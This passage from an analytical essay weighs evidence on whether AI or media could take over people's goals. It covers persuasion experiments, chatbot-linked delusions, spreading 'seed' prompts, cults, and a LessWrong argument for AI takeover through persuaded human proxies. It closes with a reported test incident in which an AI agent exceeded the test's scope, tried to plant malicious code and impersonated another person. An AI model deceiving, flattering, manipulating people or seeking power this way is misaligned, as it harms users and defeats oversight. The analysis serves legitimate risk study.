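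Political campaigns do no better. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on methods such as doorstep visits, phone calls and advertisements. Their best estimate was that these methods had zero effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. They found exceptions when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign put great effort into finding persuadable voters, or when campaigns contacted voters long before polling day and the effect was measured immediately, though these early effects faded. Vargiu and Nai, who cite this work, put the effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point.

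Advertising therefore sets a lower bound close to zero on how much media can influence people. The results support little more than the view that media can nudge a preference or bring a product to mind. But they don't set an upper bound. Most of the brands were household names, so another advertisement could add little to what shoppers already knew. Rival brands and candidates also advertise, and their efforts partly cancel out. A sender with no rivals and an unfamiliar message might have more influence, as the chatbot discussing psychedelic drugs did.

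### What feeds do

A social media feed mainly has to keep people looking, and depends much less than an advertisement on changing their opinions. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) paid some people to use social media less for a few weeks and gave others a tool for setting limits on their own phones. The paid group still used social media less after the payments stopped, which suggests that their earlier use was partly habit. The group with the tool chose to set limits and cut their use substantially, although nobody paid them to.

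From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This figure is less certain than the raw results because it depends on their economic model of how people form habits and plan ahead. By this estimate, someone who scrolls for an hour a day would scroll for about 41 minutes if they always acted as they had wanted to beforehand.

The other 19 minutes are the clearest case in this evidence of media overriding people's own wishes. The feed captures their attention and probably forms a habit. But it gives them nothing to plan for, and many people resisted it when they had a simple way to do so.

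Feeds seem to have less effect on what people believe. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023) reports an experiment during the 2020 American election campaign in which Guess and colleagues replaced the usual ranking of posts on Facebook and Instagram with chronological order for some users. Over the next three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political knowledge and their hostility towards the other party did not change detectably.

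In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues did find a change when they altered one kind of content. They moved hostile political posts up or down the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days. People felt about two points out of 100 warmer towards the opposing party when they saw fewer such posts, and about two points colder when they saw more. This is a small change in preference, in the broad sense that includes liking and disliking.

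The two results are compatible. A ranking designed to hold attention does so, and any effect on opinions is a side effect that may differ in direction from person to person. The users of X, by contrast, all received a change designed to push one particular feeling in one direction. We still don't know what a large platform could do to opinions if it tried to change them for a year.

### From the laboratory to the field

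*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looked for AI influence in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found almost none, though it ought to show up in elections if AI systems can out-argue world champions. Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants had signed up, gave their attention to long, detailed messages, and trusted the AI by default.

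One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7% of them replied. Of those, 10% to 20% kept talking for an hour or more. Suppose a campaign texts a million people, gets the same reply rate, and changes the vote of one in ten who reply, the proportion Rand reported for Canada and Poland. It would gain 1,700 votes, or 0.17% of the people it contacted. So a chatbot could be as persuasive in the field as in the laboratory and still have no more effect than an ordinary political advertisement.

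In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also sees getting people's attention as the main obstacle to AI persuasion. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A chatbot's words cost almost nothing, so if AI saves only a quarter to a half, most of the money probably goes on reaching people.

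Some of Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. He notes that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, and that the polls then underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. But polls go wrong for many reasons, and a four-point error could easily hide an effect of half a point. There is also no reason why a television advertisement should persuade better because its images were made with AI.

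The same goes for the foreign propaganda campaigns that OpenAI has exposed. None of the five in its first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This is good evidence that the campaigns failed to find readers, but we can learn very little from it about how readers would have responded.

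The experiments also differ from an election because participants hear only one side between the first rating and the second, while voters see the other party's leaflets and hear what their neighbours think. Vargiu and Nai add that people outside a laboratory can ignore a source. Some of the fading in the follow-ups may have happened because people heard the opposing case, although nobody tested this.

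Lack of trust seems to be less of an obstacle than either of these. Nature Asia (2025) notes that the people in the voter experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, and it still succeeded. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a separate study in which messages labelled as AI-generated were no less persuasive. Everyone in these experiments was talking to a stranger, so a friend or a family doctor might still have an advantage over a chatbot or a debater.

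Linch places today's AI systems somewhere between an average person and an average professional in overall persuasive ability. That is well below what the contests with debaters suggest, because he gives more weight to how little AI influence is visible in the world. He also defines persuasion more broadly, to include building relationships and inventing ideologies, which a 14-minute conversation cannot test.

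### When people already come to the machine

The best reply to these sceptics is that some senders already have people's attention. A campaign has to interrupt people, for example with a text message they may not answer, but hundreds of millions of people open a chatbot every week because they want its help.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers each choose a book to receive from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". People using the search page, which put sponsored books near the top, chose one 22.4% of the time, hardly more than chance. The rate was about the same with a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first. When the chatbot had instructions to promote them, the rate rose to 61.2%.

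Warnings and "Sponsored" labels only reduced this to 55.5%, a drop that could have been due to chance. Telling the chatbot to hide its intentions reduced its success to 40.7%, but also made it very hard to detect, with fewer than 15% of people reporting any bias.

The effect is much larger than any in the election studies, probably because the readers wanted a recommendation and had little reason to resist one. They still chose a book, as they had set out to do, but the chatbot changed which one they preferred, perhaps by changing what they believed about it.

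Salvi and colleagues also tested whether learning which books were sponsored would change people's choices. After choosing a book, people could keep it or take a dollar instead, and between 30% and 39% kept it. They could then choose again once they knew about the sponsorship. In the groups where the chatbot had promoted books, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points, so most of those who had kept their book still wanted it. A book can be worth reading even if someone paid to promote it, so this doesn't show that the chatbot had lasting control over them.

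Linch gives a different reason to think that the experiments understate what AI can do, which is that researchers have to treat their participants ethically and manipulators don't. When OpenAI had people rate GPT-4o's arguments on topics from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds, the model scored at about the 78th percentile of human contributors. Researchers from Zurich then secretly ran GPT-4o on the forum, and its accounts scored at about the 98th percentile. The accounts used invented identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor.

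One percentile is a rating of arguments and the other reflects users who changed their minds, so the lies may not explain the gap. But the Reddit test answers part of the sceptics' case, because nobody paid the users and other commenters were competing with the AI for their attention. It doesn't answer the rest, because people who post on that forum are asking for counterarguments. As far as the evidence goes, the accounts changed beliefs.

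The sceptics therefore have a stronger case than their critics about unsolicited messages, but a weaker one about systems that people choose to consult. Nearly all the experiments on AI persuasion measured the effect of one or a few short conversations. A chatbot that someone asks for advice every day has hundreds of chances a year to return to the same subject, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question.

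## Whether an induced goal would last and spread

To take over someone's behaviour, an induced goal has to last after the stimulus ends. Suppose the woman who was saving to open a bakery came home one evening wanting only to get a candidate elected. The next morning, her bank would still move money into the bakery account, her sister would ask whether she had chosen an oven, and the friend who had agreed to share the rent would want an explanation. Each of these would remind her of her old goal and give her a reason to return to it.

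### Two pictures of recovery

The sceptic and the defender in the "Trojan Sky" discussion agreed that this kind of correction normally succeeds. The defender thought this was because people's own control over their behaviour usually carries more information than any manipulation. But the defender thought a large enough input could push the brain so far from its normal state that the original personality would break down and a new pattern could take its place.

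A simple model brings out the difference. Let *x* be how far someone's behaviour has shifted towards the sender's goal. Each day of exposure adds an amount *s*, and ordinary life removes a fraction *r* of the shift:

*x*(tomorrow) = (1 − *r*) × *x*(today) + *s*.

If *s* is 1 and *r* is 0.1, the shift levels off at *s*/*r* = 10, where each day's loss equals the gain. Once the exposure ends, the shift shrinks by a tenth a day, and about 4% of it is left after a month. A stronger stimulus raises the limit but doesn't slow the recovery, so the sender has to continue the exposure to maintain the shift.

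The defender's view requires a different kind of system, one with more than one stable state, or attractor. A ball in a bowl rolls back after a small push, but a hard enough push sends it over the rim into a neighbouring bowl, where it stays. For a new goal to last, the person's habits, friends and self-image would have to pull them back to it whenever they strayed. Religious conversion suggests that people can settle into a new state like this. It is much less clear that such a state exists for any goal a sender might pick, or that words and images alone could push someone into it.

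### Hypnosis

People differ in how strongly they respond to hypnosis, and the differences are stable. Piccione, Hilgard and Zimbardo (1989) retested 50 people 25 years after they had taken a standard test of responsiveness as students, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.71. A sender who relied on hypnosis would therefore have to look for susceptible people, and probably could not make many others susceptible.

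Orne and Evans (1965) tested whether hypnosis can make people act against their own interests. They told six deeply hypnotised volunteers to grab a venomous snake, take a coin out of acid with their bare fingers and throw the acid at an assistant, while hidden precautions kept everyone safe. Five did all of it, and so did all six people in another group who were pretending to be hypnotised. Volunteers said afterwards that they had assumed the researchers would not let anyone get hurt. The experiment shows how far people will trust a scientist, but it gives no reason to think that hypnosis made them more compliant.

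Barnier and McConkey (1998) gave people a stack of postcards to send back, one a day. Some received the instruction as a suggestion under hypnosis, and others as a simple request. The hypnotised people did send cards after they had gone home, but no more than the others did. Posting a card also takes little effort and doesn't conflict with anyone's plans, so people had little reason to stop once they returned to ordinary life.

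### Cults

The defender's best example of failed correction was the cult. In *The Making of a Moonie*, Eileen Barker (1984) studied more than a thousand people who attended the Unification Church's residential workshops around London in 1979. About 90% did not join, and most of those who joined left within two years. So fewer than one visitor in twenty was still a member two years later, although all of them had been interested enough to give up a weekend.

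Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*, had followed some of the same church's early American recruits. People tended to become committed members after they had made close friends in the group and when they had few or weak ties outside it. In the model, isolation lowers *r*, because it removes the companions who would have pulled the recruit back, and the group's affection raises *s*. Since the ceiling is *s*/*r*, doubling *s* or halving *r* alone would double it, while doing both would raise it fourfold.

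Cults are poor evidence that an induced goal would last without continued exposure. A member who has stayed for ten years has had ten years of exposure, so we can't tell whether the goal would survive without the group. Many members left, which suggests that it often does not. Barker's figures do show that a few people, who were partly self-selected, will organise their lives around a group's goals as long as the group supports them. An image or a film could not provide that support, but a chatbot that someone talks to every day might.

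### Beliefs that stay changed

The most durable effect of AI conversation so far is a drop in belief in conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds of messages. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later.

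The immediate effect held up in *Just the Facts* (2026), where people's belief in their chosen theory fell from 80.5 to 65.9 points out of 100 after the dialogue, compared with a drop of 1.4 points in a control group. Of those who started above the midpoint of the scale, 23.1% ended below it. A single message that the AI tailored to the person had more than three-quarters of the dialogue's effect, so most of the effect did not require a conversation.

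The effect lasted two months without fading, which is striking because political opinions in similar experiments lost more than half their shift in one month. One possible reason is that what people hear afterwards reinforces the first kind of change and weakens the second. Someone who stops believing that the moon landings were fake now agrees with most of their relatives, newspapers and encyclopedias, while someone who has just warmed to an unfamiliar policy soon hears from people who oppose it. If so, the result gives little reason to expect an unusual induced goal to last, because nearly everything the target heard afterwards would count against it.

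The participants also changed a belief rather than a goal. People who cared about the truth before the conversation still cared about it afterwards, which is probably why the facts persuaded them.

### Delusions linked to chatbots

A delusion seems more likely to resist correction. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) quotes the standard psychiatric manual, which defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change when people meet conflicting evidence. Since 2025, journalists and doctors have described many people who developed or deepened such beliefs while talking to chatbots.

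Moore and colleagues obtained the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person, and some cover only months. The researchers used a language model to label each message and checked a sample by hand. Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. About half of the users developed theories about subjects such as faster-than-light travel, and one tried to found a church.

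After a message in which either side expressed romantic interest, conversations went on for more than twice as long. But people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to flirt, so this doesn't show that the romance kept them talking. Moore and colleagues also left out logs without signs of delusion, so they could not compare these users with the many who chat for months and come to no harm.

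Ordinary reasoning can produce a spiral like this. Suppose someone thinks the odds are a thousand to one against a theory, and a chatbot supplies ten true facts that are each twice as likely if the theory is right as if it is wrong. If they take these facts for a fair sample of the evidence, they will multiply the odds in its favour by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and conclude that the theory is about as likely as not. But if the chatbot picked only facts that would please them, the facts are very weak evidence for the theory. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) finds, in a mathematical model, that flattery can lead even perfect reasoners into false certainty. Restricting the flattering chatbot to true statements makes this less common but does not prevent it.

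*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports sent to a support group, about half of them by relatives, partners or friends. Clinicians found clear descriptions of delusions in 102. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious. Over half of the reports mentioned social isolation, about one in six mentioned a lost job, and four described a death by suicide. In the 84 reports that gave a duration, symptoms had typically lasted four months. Thirty people still had symptoms and eight had recovered, while the other reports did not clearly mention either.

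The four-month duration does not show that the delusions outlasted their cause. The median length of chatbot use was 12 months, so many of these people were probably still talking to the chatbot while they were ill and, like Barker's long-standing members, were still being exposed. People whose symptoms passed quickly may also have been less likely to contact a support group.

### How common the delusions are

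OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Morrin and colleagues cite a figure of 900 million weekly users, of whom 0.07% would be about 630,000 people.

OpenAI warns that rare conditions are hard to count. Suppose one user in 10,000 has such an emergency, and the detection system catches every case but also flags six healthy users in every 10,000. The estimated rate would be 0.07%, but six of every seven flagged users would be healthy. The estimate also doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Roughly one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so nearly a billion users would include around three million people with the condition even if chatbots had no effect on it.

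Medical records give a much smaller number. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at one American medical centre between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients, or 0.013%, whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. The resemblance to OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania is probably a coincidence, because one is a share of patients and the other a share of messages, though Bergson and colleagues say their result converges with OpenAI's figures. The true share of patients is probably higher, because the search could find only cases in which a clinician had learned about the chatbot use and recorded it.

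### Cause and prior vulnerability

Bergson and colleagues also judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases, become the subject of the delusion in six, and set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

That seems to conflict with another of their findings, that 17 of the 28 were in their first episode of psychosis. However, 25 of the 28 had a history of psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of those 17 did too. Unless they were first prescribed it during that episode, most of the 17 had earlier problems of some kind. A chatbot that agrees with everything may do the most harm early in an illness, because the person still has doubts that a friend might have strengthened.

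Individual cases usually involve several possible causes. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could digitally resurrect a dead sibling through a chatbot. She had recently gone 36 hours without sleep and had started taking a stimulant again. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose mania it attributes to drugs. The chatbot seemed to confirm his delusions and contradicted the medical advice he received.

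Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, point out that people with psychosis have long built books, films, music and new technology into their delusions. Unlike a film, though, a chatbot can tell the user they are right. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a person's vulnerabilities interact with the chatbot's flattery and its tendency to make things up. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* adds that users who deteriorate tend to drift over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point. We would not expect this pattern if one well-chosen message could push people past a threshold.

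The timing gives some support to the idea that chatbots contribute. In Morrin and colleagues' reports, harm mostly began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations and admitted that an update had made its GPT-4o model too flattering. But the number of users was also growing, and the survey opened in August 2025, when people would have remembered recent events best. A study that followed a large group of users over time and compared those who had more and less flattering models would give stronger evidence.

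The problem continued after GPT-4o, though OpenAI says that an update to GPT-5 cut undesirable responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. *DelusionEval* (2026) tests chatbots on 677 conversation histories from 18 people who had been through such spirals, and finds that current models still behave in ways characteristic of those spirals.

The test that separates deception from takeover is unreliable for delusions. A deluded person cannot take in the truth, so their behaviour may survive every correction even though their underlying goals are the same. One user in Moore and colleagues' study came to believe that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, and concluded that he had to kill the company's employees. This looks like a new goal from the outside, but it might equally be an ordinary wish to stop a massacre, combined with a belief that nobody could change.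 In either case, the strict definition is not met, because it requires someone else to have chosen the goal for him. If a sender could reliably cause a particular delusion, the distinction between deception and takeover would matter little to the victims, but these chatbots seem to have reinforced whatever the user brought to them.

### "The Rise of Parasitic AI"

Some users seem to have worked for their chatbots. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) describes a pattern she found by reading hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. In April 2025, people began announcing that they had "awakened" a personality in ChatGPT, usually in GPT-4o. They posted manifestos on its behalf, lost interest in their earlier subjects, and then started projects such as founding forums, campaigning for AI rights and promoting a loose mystical creed about spirals.

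Many also spread what Lopez calls seeds, short prompts that bring out a similar personality in somebody else's chatbot. She tried a few, and about half worked even in the later GPT-5. Others shared "spores", longer files that would let a particular personality reappear in a new conversation or a different company's model. Lopez calls the relationship parasitic when it harms the user, although she thinks some cases are benign and psychosis is the exception.

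Lopez's post is good evidence that the pattern exists, because the accounts were public and the same odd features recurred. It can't show how common the pattern is, because people who talked to such a personality in private left no public record. She names heavy cannabis or psychedelic use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but she had no comparison group. To tell whether cannabis use predicts anything, we would need to know how common it is among similar Reddit users who never awakened a chatbot.

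One commenter objected that Lopez had left out what the users believed. Someone who thinks a conscious being is trapped and asking for help may post its manifesto out of kindness. The commenter compared her approach to describing Christianity as a strange text that makes people build large halls and read it aloud, without mentioning that Christians think it is true. Lopez replied that good motives don't stop a relationship from being parasitic, and that many users also acted out of a sense of their own importance, which the AI had encouraged.

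If the commenter is right that users were helping what they took to be a sentient being, they had a false belief and an old goal, like the grandmother in the fraud example. The way people recovered supports this reading. According to Lopez, they most often recovered after catching the AI in a lie too blatant to ignore. The phenomenon also subsided noticeably in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for a few days, and people began returning to their previous interests. A goal that fades when its source loses credibility or goes offline fits the single bowl much better than the second one.

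Even so, these users planned and worked for months on projects that many of them would probably have dismissed a year earlier. Of the cases in which AI has influenced people, this comes closest to the subtler glitchers in Ngo's story. The main difference is the lack of a sender who planned the effect. Lopez thinks it possible that the AI did this deliberately, but more likely that the pattern arose without intent and persisted because it readily led people to repeat it.

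### Passing on a stimulus

Unlike Ngo's glitchers, a real person could not pass on a finely tuned pattern of light through gestures, because deliberate behaviour carries only about ten bits per second and nobody can move as precisely as a screen can display an image.

The biochemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate copying has to be for genetic molecules to survive, and the same reasoning applies here. Suppose a pattern has *n* bits, a carrier gets each bit wrong with probability *ε*, and a single mistake ruins the effect. A copy is then intact with probability (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. If each carrier makes *R* copies, the pattern dies out unless *R*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ is more than 1, which means that *n* must be less than about

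ln *R* / *ε*.

If each glitcher makes ten copies with one error per thousand bits, the longest message they can pass on is about 2,300 bits. A minute of gestures might carry at most 28,000 bits, and passing on that many would require fewer than one error in 12,000 bits.

People who tell others to look at the sky don't have to reproduce the pattern themselves, because the sky supplies it. The same is true of anyone who shares a link to a video. Computers copy the video exactly, and the person only recommends it.

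Whether the effect then spreads depends on how often it works. Suppose each victim gets ten people to watch. If it takes hold in 5% of them, each victim produces half a new one on average, and an outbreak that starts with 1,000 people ends with about 2,000. If it takes hold in 20%, the number of new victims doubles each round, and one case leads to about a million new ones in the twentieth round. The outbreak grows only if the rate is above one in ten. Roughly that share of Barker's visitors joined the Unification Church, so each member would have had to bring about ten people to a workshop to replace themselves, and more if some recruits later left.

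### Why self-repairing ideas spread better

The copying limit assumes that errors are not corrected. People who retell a joke rarely remember the exact words, but the joke survives because anyone who sees why it is funny can rebuild it. People who pass on a telephone number with a wrong digit can't correct it this way, because the other digits don't show what it should be.

In a discussion of what might happen when people pass messages along very long chains, one writer argued that repetition alone would not make a manipulative pattern last. People's natural reactions would also have to restore the pattern when something disturbed it. Flashing lights that brainwash viewers into reproducing the same flashes would do badly, because viewers would have no reason to correct a flash that was slightly wrong. The writer expected the patterns that do last to look like exaggerated versions of ordinary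 human nature. Another participant, who had been thinking mainly about text that might work like seizure-inducing lights, found this a good reason to worry less about such text.

The chatbot personalities Lopez describes fit the argument quite well. One user in Moore and colleagues' study had the chatbot write a message to preserve its personality, then pasted the message into one conversation after another and kept improving it. When the personality faded, the user repaired it, apparently out of attachment. The repair depended on a desire for companionship that people have without a machine's help.

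*Persona Parasitology*, a response to Lopez, considers what else would follow if these personalities behaved like parasites. It argues that the underlying idea is what spreads and the personality is only a symptom, so a friendly and sincere personality can still be part of a harmful pattern. Patterns that depend on a long relationship should evolve to do the user less harm, because a user in hospital can't keep talking. Patterns that spread through text left online for future models to learn from can do more harm, because their spread no longer depends on the user once the text is posted. Behaviour that helps the pattern spread, such as sharing seeds, should persist while the spirals and alchemical symbols change. The paper proposes checking for distinct strains in late 2026, and says that finding none would count against strong selection.

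Self-repair limits which goals a sender can choose. People will restore an idea that offers friendship, importance or the chance to help someone, but they are likely to drop or distort an arbitrary instruction as they pass it on, because they have no reason to restore it. A sender could attach the instruction to an idea that people want to spread, as writers of chain letters do when they promise good luck and ask for a dollar. Written text helps, because a copied letter keeps every word whether or not the reader cares about it. But if the letter asked for a thousand dollars, most people would throw it away, and some would copy it without that line.

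## Whether a modest advantage in persuasion would be enough for catastrophe

An AI only slightly more persuasive than people might gain a great deal of power without giving anyone a new goal, much as a chain letter that asks for a dollar can make its author rich if enough people send one. The AI could help people who already wanted power, or deceive a few who controlled something important. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes this case. Its author expects that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, would have quicker routes to power, but sets those aside to see how far persuasion could take it.

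### An AI with human proxies

The argument has four premises:

1. People have become dictators, and persuasion was an important part of how they did it.
2. An AI could back many ambitious people at once, drop those who failed and give more help to those who made progress.
3. An AI that could persuade a few well-placed people might not need a mass following at all.
4. A dictator's power over a country would be enough for an AI that wanted to stop depending on humans.

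The author supports the last premise by pointing out that Stalin got the atomic bomb. A dictator who served an AI could likewise order a country to build whatever would let the AI do without people. One commenter asked what an AI would do with its power if it could not yet run a civilisation alone. Another replied that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the development of robots that could do the work, and then take over.

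An AI could turn a small advantage in persuasion into a larger one by backing many people. Suppose that reaching power means winning twenty contests in a row, each as uncertain as a coin toss. About one candidate in a million would win them all. If the AI's help raised the chance of winning each contest to 55%, about one in 156,000 would, nearly seven times as many. Each candidate would still be very unlikely to succeed, but backing many would take less effort if the AI dropped those who lost, because the average candidate would last only about two contests.

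None of these candidates would be taken over in the strict sense, because they wanted power before the AI came along. That ambition makes them easy to recruit but hard to control, since a dictator who no longer needs help can ignore whoever provided it. The author expects AI surveillance to help future dictators control their subordinates, but that would not give the AI control over the dictator.

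If the people persuaded already hold powerful positions, the persuader does not have to gain power gradually. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, describes influence over a human as a weak link in many other risks, including the theft of an AI model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The LessWrong author suggests the head of an AI company as a target. Such a company's models write code that runs almost everywhere, so whoever controlled the company could plant spyware, and its chatbot might reach nearly a billion people. The author thinks these executives would be unusually easy to win over, because they already expect AI to go well and are biased towards things they helped to create, but offers no test of this impression.

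A persuasion method that rarely works is more useful for winning over some members of a large group than for winning over particular people. If it works on 1% of people, a sender who tries it on 10,000 strangers will win over about a hundred. A sender who needs one of five particular executives has only about a 5% chance of winning over any of them. The author cites users who developed delusions with chatbots as proof that AI can already "hack" people, but those users were whoever happened to be susceptible, not people chosen for their jobs.

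### Losing control without a single powerful agent

People could also lose control of their future gradually, with no single agent behind it. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, imagines religions, political movements and other ideologies using AI to keep their members and recruit new ones. The tools he describes include software that tests which messages work, feeds that filter what people read, chatbots, and coaches that advise a user on how to persuade a particular person. Weak versions of most of these already existed. He also considers an input that makes its target switch sides, but presumes it would work only on AIs, because an attacker can steal a copy of an AI and experiment on it at length.

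Kokotajlo expected the largest movements to have the most money and data, and therefore the best tools, which would leave the world with fewer, stronger ideologies. A reader suggested that the number of ideologies might stay the same while each became harder to leave, and Kokotajlo conceded that he may have been wrong to emphasise the number. In both versions, people become worse at noticing and solving shared problems, and war and revolution become more likely.

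He thinks even a 10% improvement in how fast an idea spreads is important. If a movement starts with 1% of the population and grows 10% faster than everyone else in each round of recruitment, it will have just over half the population after 50 rounds. But it would need to keep its advantage for all 50 rounds, and its rivals could buy the same tools in that time.

Kokotajlo did not think AI was likely to drive the world insane. He expected slow progress and improving defences, and gave a 5% chance that this problem mattered more than traditional AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. His claim that public reasoning had worsened over the previous decade was mostly an impression. He notes that some people have suggested the printing press and radio contributed to religious wars and totalitarianism. They may have, but so did many other things.

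One commenter doubted that anyone could use these tools to make people devote themselves to an arbitrary goal such as manufacturing paperclips, because people would be drawn to more attractive causes. Kokotajlo agreed. The danger he describes is therefore mainly that people will hold more rigidly to convictions they already find appealing. That could be catastrophic even if nobody intended it, but it is very weak evidence that a sender could choose what people want.

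### Competition for power

The LessWrong post grew out of a debate with a friend who thought the market for power is mostly efficient. In an efficient stock market, easy profits disappear because traders quickly take them. By analogy, if there were an easy way to gain power, ambitious people would already be using it and their rivals would be copying or blocking it. A new method of persuasion may also stop working as it becomes familiar, because people talk to each other, grow suspicious and change the rules, whereas an attack on a computer can work instantly on every machine that runs the same software.

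*my brush with superhuman persuasion* describes a small example of such competition. The author opened a market on Manifold, where people bet play money on future events, and promised to try hard to settle it as "no". Users had to persuade the author to settle it as "yes". A couple of hundred people placed bets and lobbied for whichever answer would pay them. The author concluded that persuasion is "thermostatic", because the harder one side pushed, the harder the other pushed back.

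Yet the author settled the market as "yes", despite initially giving that outcome about a 20% chance. Users had pledged about $4,000 to charity, and the most persistent lobbyist had turned out to be pleasant in person. So competition did not protect a decision that depended on one person. Persuasion also doesn't always provoke pressure in the opposite direction. A commenter pointed out that when a few people urge someone to drink, others often join in.

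The LessWrong author replies to the friend that revolutions are common and that dictators have often held power for life. The market for power can fail because the winner can stop others from competing. A dictator can imprison the opposition, whereas a shop that attracts customers with a clever advertisement has to keep attracting them. A small or temporary lead in persuasion is therefore most dangerous where one success is hard to reverse.

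Commenters disagreed about who would benefit if everyone had the same tools. One expected more people to compete for power, which would spread it more evenly. Another replied that a small group with the most expensive machinery could use it to increase its advantage. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) considers how elites could shape public preferences as AI makes persuasion cheaper. Elites have a reason to try, because major decisions in a democracy usually need a majority or broad agreement. Cheap persuasion may therefore help people who already have power at least as much as it helps their challengers.

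### How much depended on circumstances

If charismatic leaders owed their success mostly to their circumstances, a slightly better speaker would gain little. Selb and Munzert (2018) tested this for Hitler in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, which estimates how his speeches from 1927 to 1933 affected the vote. They found that the speeches had "a negligible impact on the Nazis' electoral fortunes", as quoted in the American Jewish newspaper The Forward. They give more weight to weak state institutions and to voters' alienation from the established parties.

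The only exception was the presidential runoff of 1932, which followed a short, intense and one-sided campaign. That supports the argument from competition, since the speeches helped when the other side was doing less to answer them. But Hitler's party never won a majority in a free election, and he became chancellor because a few conservative politicians talked President Hindenburg into appointing him. His rise therefore gives some support to the premise about well-placed people, although it is also the case that most weakens the premise about charismatic speakers.

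The LessWrong author accepts that circumstances matter but reasonably thinks an AI could still find the right ones. It could wait, as Lenin did through years of failure before the First World War gave him an opening. It might also help create a crisis, and mass unemployment caused by AI could provide one anyway.

The author's other reply is weaker. Most dictators were unusually open about wanting power, and some wrote down their plans years in advance, which the author takes as evidence that they were steering events. But even if every dictator was ambitious, ambition might rarely lead to power. To find out how much ambition and skill contribute, we would need to count the equally ambitious people who failed.

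### A possible ceiling on persuasion

A superintelligent player can do no better than draw with a careful child at noughts and crosses. Chess has far more room for skill, partly because its rules are fixed and every game has a clear result. Persuasion may be more like noughts and crosses, because social life is noisy and people resist when they notice that someone is trying to influence them. If skill mattered much more than timing, we might also expect some politicians to have risen to power repeatedly in different political systems, but we have no good examples. A commenter on the LessWrong post adds that evolution has probably favoured persuasive people for a very long time, so humans may already be close to the limit of persuasive ability.

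Those who think superhuman persuasion is possible reply that the limit on persuasion may be low for speeches to a crowd but high for conversations with one person, because so much information about most of us is online. The evidence so far is against this. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personal information made AI only slightly more persuasive. The AI's lead over elite debaters also seems to have come more from how much it said than from skill, which fits a low limit.

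However, a low ceiling on persuasive skill does not limit how many conversations an AI can have. An AI no better than a good canvasser could spend fifteen minutes alone with every voter willing to talk to it, which no politician can do. It could also try many times to persuade the same person, or approach everyone who has access to a particular system. The low ceiling is therefore strong evidence against an irresistible message, but much weaker evidence against an AI gaining power through ordinary persuasion on a huge scale.

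### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to deceive one well-placed person during a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

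In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and proposed the code from an account it had created. According to the technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, it then used a second account to pose as another person and endorse the change.

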